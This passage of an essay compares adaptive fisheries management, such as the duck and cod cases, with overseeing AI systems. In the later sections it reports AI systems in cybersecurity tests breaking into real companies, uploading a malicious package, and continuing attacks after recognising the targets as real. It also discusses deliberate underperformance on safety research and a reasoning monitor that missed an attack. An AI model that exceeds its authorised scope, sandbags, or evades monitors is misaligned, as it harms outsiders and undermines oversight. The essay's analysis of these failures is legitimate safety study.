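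The weights rank the models against each other, so they can't show that all of the models are wrong. Suppose one model predicts 10 million ducks and another 9 million, each with a standard error of 1 million, and the count is 7 million. If the two started with equal weight, the model that predicted 9 million now has 92% of the weight. The manager may become much more confident in that model, although its prediction was 2 million too high.

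This matters more as the climate changes. If drier springs alter how many ducklings a given number of ponds can support, all of the original models may become wrong at once. The procedure also recommended the most generous season for more than 20 years from 1997, so the records contain little evidence of how ducks respond to tighter rules. A check like the tuna commission's provision for exceptional circumstances would help. Before updating the weights, staff would assess whether the count was plausible under any of the models.

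### Whether to move the reference point

When a stock's productivity changes, managers must also decide whether to change the target they measure it against. Szuwalski and colleagues call this an unresolved question and warn that adjusting a target for worse conditions can lead managers to fish a declining stock harder.

The earlier Schaefer stock shows how. It has a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes, a growth rate *r* of 0.4 and a target of 500 tonnes. Suppose the rule lets the fleet take 20% of the stock when it is at or above the target, and proportionally less when it is below. If the stock is now at 350 tonnes, the fleet may take 14%, or 49 tonnes. If managers decide that the sea has changed and lower the target to 300 tonnes, the fleet may take the full 20%, or 70 tonnes.

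The table shows where the stock and the yearly catch end up under each target, for three possible causes of the decline.

| What has happened | Target stays at 500 tonnes | Target lowered to 300 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Only overfishing; the sea has not changed | Stock 500, catch 100 | Stock 500, catch 100, but recovery starts at half the speed |
| The sea supports 600 tonnes instead of 1,000 | Stock 375, catch 56 | Stock 300, catch 60 |
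| The sea supports 600 tonnes, and *r* has halved | Stock 273, catch 30 | Stock 200, catch 27 |

Lowering the target adds at most 4 tonnes a year to the catch and leaves fewer fish whenever the sea has changed. In the last row it also reduces the catch, because the managers lowered the target but kept the 20% rate, which is too high for a slower-growing stock.

An outdated target can do more harm under a stricter rule. If managers closed the fishery whenever the stock was below 500 tonnes, and the sea could now support only 450, the fishery would never reopen. Vert-pre and colleagues raise a similar concern about US law, under which limits on stocks that have declined naturally can restrict fishing for healthy species caught alongside them.

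### Northern cod since 2024

Canada has been having this argument about northern cod. It ended the 1992 moratorium in 2024, after scientists revised their assessment model and lowered the limit below which they consider the stock critical. The limit is now 40% of the biomass that would produce maximum sustainable yield, and the healthy zone begins at 80%. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, with a plausible range of 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the limit, with a 70% chance that the stock is in the healthy zone.

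In June 2026 the Canadian government raised the commercial quota for northern cod from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes. According to its *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026), the stock was healthy for the first time since the moratorium, and the decision was based on peer-reviewed science. Total fishing would take 12% of the stock. The government left the quota for capelin, the small fish that cod eat, unchanged so that the cod would have enough food.

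Oceana Canada objects that the rating changed more than the stock did. It points out that scientists considered the same amount of cod critically depleted only a few years ago, and that capelin are at about a fifth of their pre-collapse level. Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, accepts that the stock is rebuilding, but it had asked the government to keep total removals at the previous 42,867 tonnes until growth had lasted longer, partly because nobody fully monitors the recreational catch.

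The official assessment supports part of each case. Its scientists acknowledge that successive assessments have lowered the MSY biomass, and the limits with it, so the stock's apparent condition has improved more than its actual size justifies. But they estimate that the spawning stock grew about 60%, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026. Oceana Canada's statement that there has been no meaningful increase in cod is hard to reconcile with that estimate. Under the 2026 limits, the stock would still have been slightly below the healthy zone in 2025, so the latest change of category does reflect estimated growth.

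The estimate of growth is uncertain, partly because the 2025 survey was incomplete. Fishers have also returned fewer tags from cod than scientists expected, and nobody knows why. The scientists have left out all tagging data since 2020 because the data conflicted with surveys and catches. Taken literally, the low returns would suggest that the fleet is catching a small share of a larger stock, so leaving them out is not obviously an optimistic choice.

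The scientists' projections show a smaller difference between the options than the public argument suggests. If removals stayed at 42,867 tonnes, they estimate a 36% chance the stock would be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 68% chance it would be in the healthy zone. With 64,301 tonnes, which is close to the total Oceans North expects under the new quota, the chances are 44% and 60%. Waiting would therefore have reduced the risk moderately, but would have meant giving up about 21,000 tonnes of commercial quota a year.

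These figures depend on conditions staying much as they are. The assessment estimates that natural causes killed about 23% of cod aged five and over in 2025, but the yearly figure has ranged from 20% to 59% since 1995. If it returned to the average, about another 15% of the adult fish would die each year, which is more than the whole 12% harvest. This is the strongest argument the government's critics have, because two good years are weak evidence of how long good conditions will last.

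Scientists have not settled how much changing conditions contributed to the original collapse. Myers and Cadigan concluded that fishing alone could explain it, but the current assessment model estimates that natural deaths rose sharply around 1992–94, to a rate that would kill more than 90% of adult cod in a year.

### A developer that changed its thresholds

AI developers can change their reference points too. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, rated dangerous abilities at four levels, from low to critical. One of these abilities was persuasion, the power to change what people believe, and in 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for it. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four levels with the present two and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it would handle the risk through rules on how its systems behave and how customers use them. The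 revision removed GPT-4o's persuasion rating without any change to the model.

OpenAI may have had good reasons for the revision, since a developer learns which thresholds are useful. The new framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such an adjustment would respond to the market rather than to evidence about OpenAI's own systems, much as a fishery manager might raise a quota because a neighbouring country had raised its own.

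Outsiders could judge such changes more easily if overseers reported results against both the old and the new threshold for a year or two. For northern cod, this would separate growth in the stock from the effect of lowering the limit. For an AI system, it would show whether the system became safer or was just held to a looser definition of safe.

### When learning pays

In the salmon example, the gains from a probe took five generations to make up for the losses it caused, assuming the river stayed the same for at least that long.

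Suppose a probe costs a fleet 100 tonnes of catch a year for three years. The knowledge it produces is worth an average of 40 tonnes a year afterwards, for as long as it stays true. Without any change, the probe would pay for itself after 7.5 years. Now let *s* be the chance, each year, that the stock changes so much that the lesson no longer holds. The expected gain is

*(1 − s)³ × 40 / s*

The term *(1 − s)³* is the chance that the lesson is still true when the three-year probe ends. The rest of the formula is the yearly gain multiplied by the average time the lesson stays true after that.

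| Average time between shifts | Chance that the lesson outlasts the probe | Expected gain (tonnes) | Gain minus the 300-tonne cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 90% | 1,084 | +784 |
| 20 years | 86% | 686 | +386 |
| 10 years | 73% | 292 | −8 |
| 5 years | 51% | 102 | −198 |

The productivity studies give only a rough idea of which row applies. The typical record in Pélissié and colleagues' study was 41 years long, which would mean about one abrupt shift per stock every 160 years. Shifts are more frequent than that, because they counted at most one in each record. If the records in the 2013 study were about as long, its 314 shifts in 230 stocks work out to one per stock every 30 years. Learning would be well worthwhile at either rate, but the averages include many stable stocks, and a stock in a fast-warming sea could belong in a much lower row.

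Some probes also take far longer than three years. Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, warned that responses to large experiments may take several decades to appear. If a stock shifts every 30 years, it may well change before such an experiment ends.

Hauser and Possingham (2008), in *Experimental or precautionary?*, calculated the best policy for a manager who harvests a simulated population over a limited period and counts the value of learning. Over short and medium periods, the best policy could be cautious, favoring an action with known, moderate benefits over an uncertain one with slightly larger expected benefits. This surprised them because many researchers had assumed that a manager who values learning will experiment more. Moore, Hauser and McCarthy (2008), in *How we value the future affects our desire to learn*, report that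 experiments rarely bring much benefit when managers discount future gains at a constant rate, especially if learning is slow.

These results are evidence against expensive experiments that give slow answers, but not against learning in general. In a changing system, a manager who stops checking will eventually rely on something that is no longer true. Small, repeated checks work better there than one large experiment. For instance, a permanent set of lightly fished areas keeps providing a comparison after conditions change.

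### Auditing a system that is replaced every six weeks

AI systems change much faster than most fish stocks because developers deliberately replace them. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions a week and find no harm. If the true harm rate is *p*, the chance of finding no harm in *n* sessions is about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so after finding no harm in *n* sessions, the reviewers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

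After six weeks they have read 6,000 sessions, which puts the rate below 1 in 2,000. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean sessions, or 30 weeks. If the developer replaces the system every six weeks and the count starts again each time, the reviewers never reach 30,000. They could read 5,000 sessions a week, but then they would reach 30,000 just as the next system arrived.

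Audits find large deteriorations more reliably than small ones. If a new release causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, the reviewers have a 95% chance of finding at least one case within three weeks. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, they have only a 45% chance in the full six weeks. A developer could widen a system's permissions only as fast as the evidence about that system allows, or keep the system in service longer for uses where a rate of 1 in 2,000 is too high.

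### How much old evidence is worth

Starting from zero is too strict if each release resembles the last. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates usually changed less between releases than within a single release, so overseers could count each session from the previous system as a fraction of a current one. Statisticians call this discounting a power prior. With a weight of 0.5, a clean session from the previous system counts as half a session, one from the system before that as a quarter, and so on.

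The table shows what six-week releases and 1,000 clean sessions a week would add up to after many releases.

| Weight on the previous system's sessions | Upper limit on the harm rate on release day | Upper limit after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The overseers can meet the target of 1 in 10,000 only if they give old sessions a weight of 0.8 or more. This tempts them to choose the weight that gives the answer they want, so they should set it beforehand, based on how closely the harm rates of past releases matched one another.

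Even a carefully chosen weight assumes that releases change gradually. If one release in ten instead differs sharply from its predecessor, old evidence alone can never make overseers more than 90% confident about a new release, however many clean sessions earlier releases had. If a sharp change would raise the harm rate from almost nothing to 1 in 5,000, six clean weeks with the new release reduce the chance that one has happened from 10% to about 3%.

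Some evidence should last longer than other evidence. What overseers learn about users, such as which frauds people attempt and how often, depends little on which system is in use. The reviewers' own error rate should also carry over to a new system. The monitor's detection rate may not, because a new system may phrase harmful replies differently, so developers would have to repeat the test with planted cases. Evidence about what a system will do when nobody is checking is the least safe to carry over, because that behavior depends on the system's training.

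Old records are also a poor guide to situations that never arose. *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming* (Boettiger, Mangel and Munch, 2014) simulated a stock with a tipping point, a size below which it could not recover. Standard statistical methods were given 40 observations taken while the stock was well above that size. They selected a model without a tipping point, because it fitted the data just as well and was simpler, and managing by that model drove the stock to extinction. A method whose predictions became less certain further from past observations did nearly as well as managing with the true model. For AI, years of sessions without problems in which users approved every action would be weak evidence about an agent that works alone for a week.

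A new system may also treat some kinds of work differently from its predecessor. Suppose a developer uses its AI systems for research, and the newest one quietly puts less effort into safety research than into other work. An overseer who relied on the earlier system's record would not expect this. A monitor that looks for harmful actions could miss it, because deliberately poor work can look like an honest failure.

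The developer could check by giving each new system matched coding tasks that differ only in how they are described, half as safety research and half as research to make AI more capable.

If the system would complete 20% of tasks under the first description and 30% under the second, about 290 tasks per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, provided the results were independent. That is far fewer than the 6,000 sessions in the audit, so the developer could repeat the comparison at every release.

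## What learning through mistakes costs, and who pays

A comparison of matched coding tasks uses some of a developer's computing time and harms nobody. Most learning involves greater losses. Managers can estimate the losses from a planned probe in advance, such as one generation's catch of salmon, but nobody agreed to bear the losses from an unplanned failure. Not learning also causes losses, because a fleet may go on catching less than it could, or a developer may go on relying on a monitor that misses a whole kind of harm.

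Walters and Hilborn calculated what the Fraser River fleet could have lost from an experiment and from keeping the existing policy. If managers had let 2 million sockeye spawn for five years instead of 1 million, and the Ricker curve was right that the extra spawners would crowd the river, the fleet would have lost about 1.8 million fish over the long run. If managers had kept the existing policy and the Beverton-Holt curve was right, the fleet would have lost about 18.5 million. Boat owners would have noticed the smaller loss within a season but never the larger one, because those fish would never have hatched.

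### The cost of the cod moratorium

The northern cod fishery shows how much harm an unplanned failure can do. When Canada closed it in 1992, about 30,000 people in Newfoundland and Labrador lost their work, many of them plant workers who had no part in setting the quota. The moratorium lasted 32 years, most of a working life. The federal government paid for income support and retraining, and budgeted C$1.9 billion for one programme alone. The province's population fell by about a tenth over the decade after the closure, though cod was not the only reason people left.

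In 1989, meeting the scientists' target would have meant cutting the quota by 141,000 tonnes, which the minister refused to do in full. If a healthy stock could have yielded 100,000 tonnes a year, half the average annual catch between 1800 and 1950, the lost catch over the 32-year moratorium comes to 3.2 million tonnes, nearly 23 times that cut. This is a rough estimate, because nobody knows whether a deep cut in 1989 would have saved the stock, and boats took small catches during parts of the closure.

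The high quotas also helped and harmed somewhat different people. Boat owners and plants had three more years of large catches, and the government put off the layoffs. The losses fell on everyone who would have fished or worked in the plants over the next three decades, including people still at school in 1989.

### Why planned experiments rarely ran

Managers have run few planned experiments, even though failures can cost this much. Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, looked back on more than 100 attempts to apply adaptive management, from restoring endangered desert fish to protecting the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed, in the sense that no experiment was ever run. In the handful of cases where one was, the monitoring had serious problems.

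Walters traced most of the failures to three institutional causes. Agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring that a large experiment needs, decision makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and nobody came forward to do all the hard work of planning and starting a complicated new programme.

Abandoning an experiment is not always a mistake, since some experiments cost more than their results are worth. An agency that stopped for that reason would still count as a failure in this tally. But Walters explains the failures in terms of money, candour and leadership, which suggests that few agencies weighed the cost of an experiment against its value.

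For *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013), Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer searched the literature and found 1,336 articles, of which only 61 explicitly claimed to put adaptive management into practice. Those 61 described 54 separate projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. Even these 13 varied greatly in whether they compared alternative actions or started from a stated model. Most projects were also short. The count misses agencies that never wrote up what they learned, so it is better evidence that researchers use the term loosely than that managers rarely learn. The review did find a small but growing number of projects that worked on complex problems.

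Walters found that officials will not admit uncertainty. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning* (2026), argue that this is a rational response to how agencies work. An official who publishes the assumptions behind a decision gives critics something to attack, especially if the outcome is bad and was only partly under the official's control. Agencies also tend to promote people who follow procedure and avoid conflict, so over the years their leaders become less suited to admitting doubt. A change of government, a lawsuit or a burst of media attention can also override a rule the agency had agreed to follow.

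Timing adds to these incentives, as the salmon example shows. The fleet gives up its catch in the year the minister approves the probe, but the returning fish arrive about four years later, perhaps under another minister. There was also an 80% chance that the river was full, so the minister would most likely have lost the fleet 100,000 fish and gained only knowledge.

Johnson and Pine describe similar pressure in the Grand Canyon, where low reservoir levels and warmer water may let smallmouth bass, a non-native predator, settle below Glen Canyon Dam. Officials may want one authoritative forecast of the invasion's severity. Johnson and Pine would have them write down rival explanations, monitor what would distinguish them, and specify in advance how their actions would change. They also recommend a "living decision record", which staff update in every cycle with the aims, models, actions,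 results and reasons for any change. They warn that without something like this, a programme can collect data for years and learn nothing from it.

Johnson and Pine argue from experience and earlier research, without new data, so their article cannot show how often each incentive was decisive. Their argument does fit the minister's decision on the northern cod quota in 1989.

### What the successful cases had in common

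The North West Shelf closures succeeded partly because the existing fishery earned little and its boats could go elsewhere. The US duck-hunting programme has lasted since 1995 partly because managers set the rules every year, so they can soon apply what they learn, and because a spring count gives them regular data. Managers also learned something their models could not have shown them. Johnson and Pine report that the original aim, the largest sustainable harvest, was a poor stand-in for what hunters valued, which was taking part in the hunt and enjoying it.

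The duck programme is weaker evidence that agencies will accept losses to gain knowledge, because its hunting seasons were nearly always generous and managers rarely had to ask hunters to give anything up.

In *Participatory adaptive management leads to environmental learning outcomes extending beyond the sphere of science*, Fujitani, McFall and colleagues (2017) worked with German angling clubs to test whether people affected by a management experiment learn more when they take part in it. The clubs manage their own waters and often stock them with fish, which can harm wild populations. Over several years, researchers and club members changed fish densities in 24 lakes to see what stocking achieved. Of the 181 members who attended workshops, some took part in the stocking experiments, some heard a standard lecture on the same subject, and a control group received neither.

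Eight months later, the anglers who took part in the experiments remembered more ecology than those who heard the lecture. They were also the only group whose beliefs and personal norms about stocking had changed, and the only one that intended to stock less. The researchers measured intentions, not how many fish the clubs later released, so the effect on the lakes may have been smaller. Still, the comparison with a lecture and a control group is stronger evidence than most of this literature offers.

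In all three cases the decision came up again, somebody had the authority to change it, and the people who controlled the experiment did not have to ask for a large sacrifice. The angling clubs shared the work most, because the members who gave up time and fish also decided what to do with the results.

### When a mistake is acceptable

Managers cannot learn much without sometimes being wrong, so they need a way to tell tolerable mistakes from the kind that closed the cod fishery. The cases above suggest five conditions:

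- The mistake is small, which means that people could bear the worst plausible result as well as the average one.
- Managers can reverse it.
- Somebody notices it quickly.
- The people who bear the cost agreed to it.
- Somebody records it in enough detail for others to learn from it.

These conditions can conflict. Letting extra fish spawn for one year costs the fleet less than doing so for four, but a single return rarely settles which explanation is right. If a manager makes a probe too small to be informative, the fleet still loses catch and the manager learns nothing. Reversibility also depends on acting quickly. Canada could cut the cod quota in any year, but by the time the evidence had persuaded ministers, a smaller quota could no longer bring the fish back quickly.

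Recording a mistake for others to use can change whether it was worth making. Suppose five rivers like the one in the salmon example each have their own fleet, and all five are in the same state, either full or half empty. If one fleet gives up 100,000 fish and keeps the result to itself, it expects to gain 20,000 fish a generation and needs five generations to recover the loss. If it shares the result, the five fleets together expect to gain 100,000 fish a generation and recover the loss in one. Splitting the loss, at 20,000 fish per fleet, would give the first fleet a reason to agree.

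### Who may impose a test

Johnson and Pine think fishers and other affected people should shape the aims and suggest options, but the legally responsible authority should decide and answer for the result. This lets a government run a probe that some people oppose. Australia could close grounds to foreign trawlers because it controlled the waters and the licences, although the crews had not agreed.

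An authority that imposes a risk on the people it governs should tell them beforehand, state what result would end the policy, and compensate those who lose most. It seems fairer to hold both experiments and existing policies to this standard than to adopt the stricter rule, used in medical research, that nobody should have to take part in an experiment without consent. In a fishery, that rule would give every boat owner a veto. It would also treat the existing policy as free of risk, but the cod quota of 235,000 tonnes was a gamble too, and the plant workers had not agreed to it.

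This reasoning does not apply to people outside the authority's control. An AI developer can run a trial on users who have agreed to it and ask its staff and contractors to accept certain risks, but it has no right to impose those risks on a company that has never heard of the test.

### AI safety tests that reached real companies

Developers run their own probes before releasing an AI system. In a capture-the-flag exercise, testers hide a piece of information in a simulated computer network and instruct the system to break in and find it. They often remove the usual safeguards to measure its full ability. As long as the network is sealed, any mistake affects only the developer and its testers.

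Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that some of these networks had not been sealed. Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about internet access. Claude's instructions stated that it had no connection, but it did.

In one test, the simulated target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it in four runs. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning, but continued the attack.

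In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get into the company's database. In a third test, an unreleased research system scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

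Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, but it had happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. When Anthropic contacted the companies involved in the first three cases, the two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly referred to the real internet as a simulation. It had changed its mind by September. Its researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it mostly continued the attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and was willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Even the research system's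 decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of the re-runs.

Anthropic had also relied too heavily on one safeguard. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely depended on the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased systems and the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. It now asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the network is sealed, to check that the exercise is solvable, and to monitor each run as it happens. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

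### Other developers had the same problem

Irregular tested systems for several companies. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its systems had broken into a real website that had the same name as a fictional target, and that Irregular had told the company about the break-in on 29 July. The day after OpenAI's report, Meta said that an Irregular test had accidentally given one of its systems internet access, and that the system had exploited a security flaw at another company. Gold identifies the system as Muse Spark in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026).

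Google's case became public much later, when The Wall Street Journal reported it on 18 September. In May, Gemini had entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in public repositories. Google says Gemini stopped each time after recognising that the company was real, and that Google made sure the companies knew. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Irregular said it notified all the affected developers in late July. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that Google has not named the version of Gemini involved.

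In a different kind of accident, the UK government's AI Security Institute had deliberately given AI systems internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but its instructions did not explain how they could use that access. The institute identified 19 events in which systems went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI system. That system reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and put a server holding attack code on the internet. The institute began the test on 25 July, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and contained the activity about an hour later.

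The table applies the five conditions to both sets of tests.

| Condition | Irregular's tests | UK institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Systems took credentials and user data from several companies, and one deleted records | The institute found no harm |
| Reversible | Companies can change passwords but cannot recall copied data | Mostly; the OpenAI system's server disappeared when the test ended |
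| Quickly noticed | After up to seven months | After three days |
| Borne by people who agreed | No | No, because systems used outside accounts and services |
| Recorded for others | Partly | Yes, with counts, times and the names of the systems |

The delay in noticing the problem was partly due to its rarity. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts it at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among about 141,000. A reviewer reading 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Ordinary alarms do not help much either, because hacking is a normal part of these exercises. A direct check for outside connections would have been far more useful than reading more records, since the fictional networks were not supposed to have any.

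The tests also harmed outsiders, and the companies had little financial reason to consider that harm. Suppose a test takes 20,000 runs, 1 in 10,000 damages a stranger, and the damage averages €200,000. The expected harm is €400,000. If a €20,000 network check would prevent it, the check is clearly worth the money overall. But a developer that never pays for the damage would spend €20,000 and lose two days with no financial benefit. The delay matters more because, according to Irregular, its tests usually have to be finished in 48 to 72 hours. A developer could correct the incentive by promising in advance to compensate anyone its tests harm.

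None of this justifies abandoning the tests. If developers stopped measuring what their systems can do, they would find out after release, when far more people would be exposed. It would be less harmful to run the tests in networks that somebody has checked.

### How well other developers could learn

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, found its first three cases the next day, and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular then told its other customers. Within about two months, OpenAI's disclosure had helped to uncover similar incidents at four developers, counting OpenAI's separate case at Irregular, which is faster than fisheries usually learn from each other.

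The chain depended on OpenAI choosing to publish its account and Anthropic choosing to go looking, though neither had to, and on the developers happening to share a contractor. A developer that tested its systems elsewhere would have had to read the reports and search on its own initiative, as Anthropic urged other companies to do.

The quality of the reports also varied. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular gave no total number of incidents and no dates. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular says it is still investigating and that it timed its post to let its customers disclose first. It has also promised a paper on safer testing.

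Public databases do not fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes automatically written summaries of AI incidents. One, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), states that no damage occurred. Another, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), apparently about the same event, describes changes to another company's systems and classifies them as harm. Someone counting incidents would probably count this one twice and could not tell how serious it was.

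Developers can also draw the wrong lesson from early reports. A developer that read only Anthropic's July account would have checked its network settings and thought less about how its AI systems behave when they cannot complete a task. Anthropic corrected the account within six weeks and published the full record of the PyPI attack so that others could analyse it. Its researchers found that a monitor reading Claude's reasoning would have missed the attack, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Any developer that relies on similar monitors can use that finding.

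Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the company's risk report under narrower terms, and they expect the terms of future reviews to differ.

Regulators may change how much companies are willing to publish. In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including whether the break-ins had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could be delayed until January, and that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment despite the exemption for research. An investigation could establish facts that the companies have left out, and a fine would make them pay for some of the harm they caused others.

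But both companies had published their incidents within weeks of finding them. If a detailed report leads to a fine and silence does not, the next company has the same reason to keep quiet as the officials Johnson and Pine describe. US aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report unintentional violations confidentially to NASA. The regulator generally waives the penalty if they report within ten days, although accidents and crimes are excluded. For AI, a regulator could reduce the fine for a prompt and complete report and raise it for a concealed incident, while still requiring the company to compensate the people whose systems it damaged.

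## Where the comparison between fisheries and AI breaks down

Better incident reports help only if somebody has the power to act on them. That power is one of several conditions for adaptive management, and many conservation problems don't meet them all. Johnson and Pine list seven questions that staff should answer before an agency calls a programme adaptive. If any answer is no, they advise considering another way to make the decision. They also limit the approach to uncertainty that evidence can reduce, which excludes "deep" uncertainty, where people do not know what they are missing.

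### Seven questions about three AI releases

Johnson and Pine had conservation agencies in mind, so the answers for AI in the table are inferences. A hosted service is one that a company runs on its own computers and users reach over the internet. An open-weight system is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so anyone can download and run a copy. The one-off release is the release of a system far more capable than any before it.

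| Question | Hosted service | Open-weight system | One-off release of a far more capable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision maker have authority over the problem? | Yes, over the system | No, once people have copies | Developers and governments may dispute it |
| Does the decision come up again? | Yes, at every release and new permission | Only for the next system | No |
| Can the people affected agree on measurable aims? | Usually, among customers | Partly | Doubtful, if some think no benefit justifies the risk |
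| Can managers list their options? | Yes | Yes before release, few afterwards | Yes: release, limit or withhold |
| Can scientists build plausible models of what will happen? | Yes, for common harms | Partly, because others will modify the system | Doubtful |
| Can monitoring test those models? | Yes, for harms that reviewers recognise | Only through outside reports and research | Only in part before release |
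| Can managers change course later? | Yes, within hours | No | Only if the developer hosts the system and the harm is reversible |

Fisheries experience is most useful for overseeing hosted AI services, which a company can fix for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight system cannot make anyone install an update. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer knows little about what they do afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Websites can delete their copies, which stops many casual users but not determined ones.

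Open weights also let outside researchers examine the system for flaws, and let people run it on their own machines without sending private data to a company. But a developer has to do most of its safety work before release. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added later, though it may also remove useful abilities.

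The closest parallel in fisheries is the arrival of a new species. If smallmouth bass start breeding below Glen Canyon Dam, changing the catch limit will not restore the river.

Some people judge an open release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing systems already make possible. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. If every release adds 5% to the total risk, the total doubles after about 14 releases, even though no single decision looked reckless at the time.

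A hosted system can also become an open one if someone steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. The "within hours" figure in the table therefore depends on the company's security.

The one-off release fails at the second question because there is no later decision for the lessons to improve. A developer can partly avoid this by releasing to a few users first and more later. Similarly, *Deconstructing Adaptive Management* (Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai, 2006) proposes that managers facing a large environmental problem apply adaptive management to part of it and then scale up. The paper also asks whether there are rules for stopping, how managers will handle surprises, and whether the plan involves trade-offs that some people consider taboo.

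Releasing a system in steps helps only with harms that appear on a small scale. If one user in ten million could build a weapon with the system's help, a trial with 1,000 trusted users will almost certainly find nothing. Gregory and colleagues warn that senior officials often like adaptive management because it lets them postpone a hard decision or leave it to someone else. A developer would be doing much the same if it promised to learn as it went from a release it could not repeat. Caps and withheld permissions suit that case better.

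### What is easier with AI

Fisheries managers see only part of what boats do, whereas a developer that hosts its AI system can record every session. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Using Observer Data*, observers aboard the boats are the only independent source of some information, such as accidental catches of protected animals. In New England's fishery for cod and other groundfish, observers covered between 14% and 32% of trips in the decade to 2019.

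Anthropic began requiring customers of its Claude Fable 5 system to accept 30 days of data retention so that it could study attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it acknowledges that the change has hurt it somewhat with customers. Thirty days is also too short for a company that wants to recheck its estimates after six months.

Experiments are easier with AI too. The areas Australia closed on the North West Shelf differed from the open ones before the closures began, but copies of an AI system are identical. A developer can run the same system a thousand times from the same starting point, change one sentence of its instructions, run it another thousand times, and attribute any consistent difference to that sentence. Simulations are also more realistic than in fisheries, because the AI system is real and only its users and surroundings are invented.

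Identical copies also have identical flaws. A disease in one salmon river may not reach the next, but if a certain phrase on an invoice makes an AI agent pay the wrong account, every company that uses the agent is exposed on the same day. A million sessions give a good estimate of how the system behaves in ordinary situations, but little information about a situation that none of them contained.

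AI trials also take much less time than fisheries trials. The trial of unapproved emails described earlier would need about 235,000 sessions in each group. A service with a million suitable sessions a day could collect both groups in about 11 hours, whereas a sockeye generation takes about four years. Some harm, such as harm from a security hole in software that an agent wrote, would still take months to show up.

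A company can also withdraw a hosted system quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that at 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both systems for every customer, which it said was necessary to comply. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the government removed the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

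The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 19 days, compared with 32 years for the northern cod moratorium. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic used the time to add a classifier to block attempts to exploit software flaws, then gradually restored access. But withdrawing a system does not undo what people have already done with it, such as copying data.

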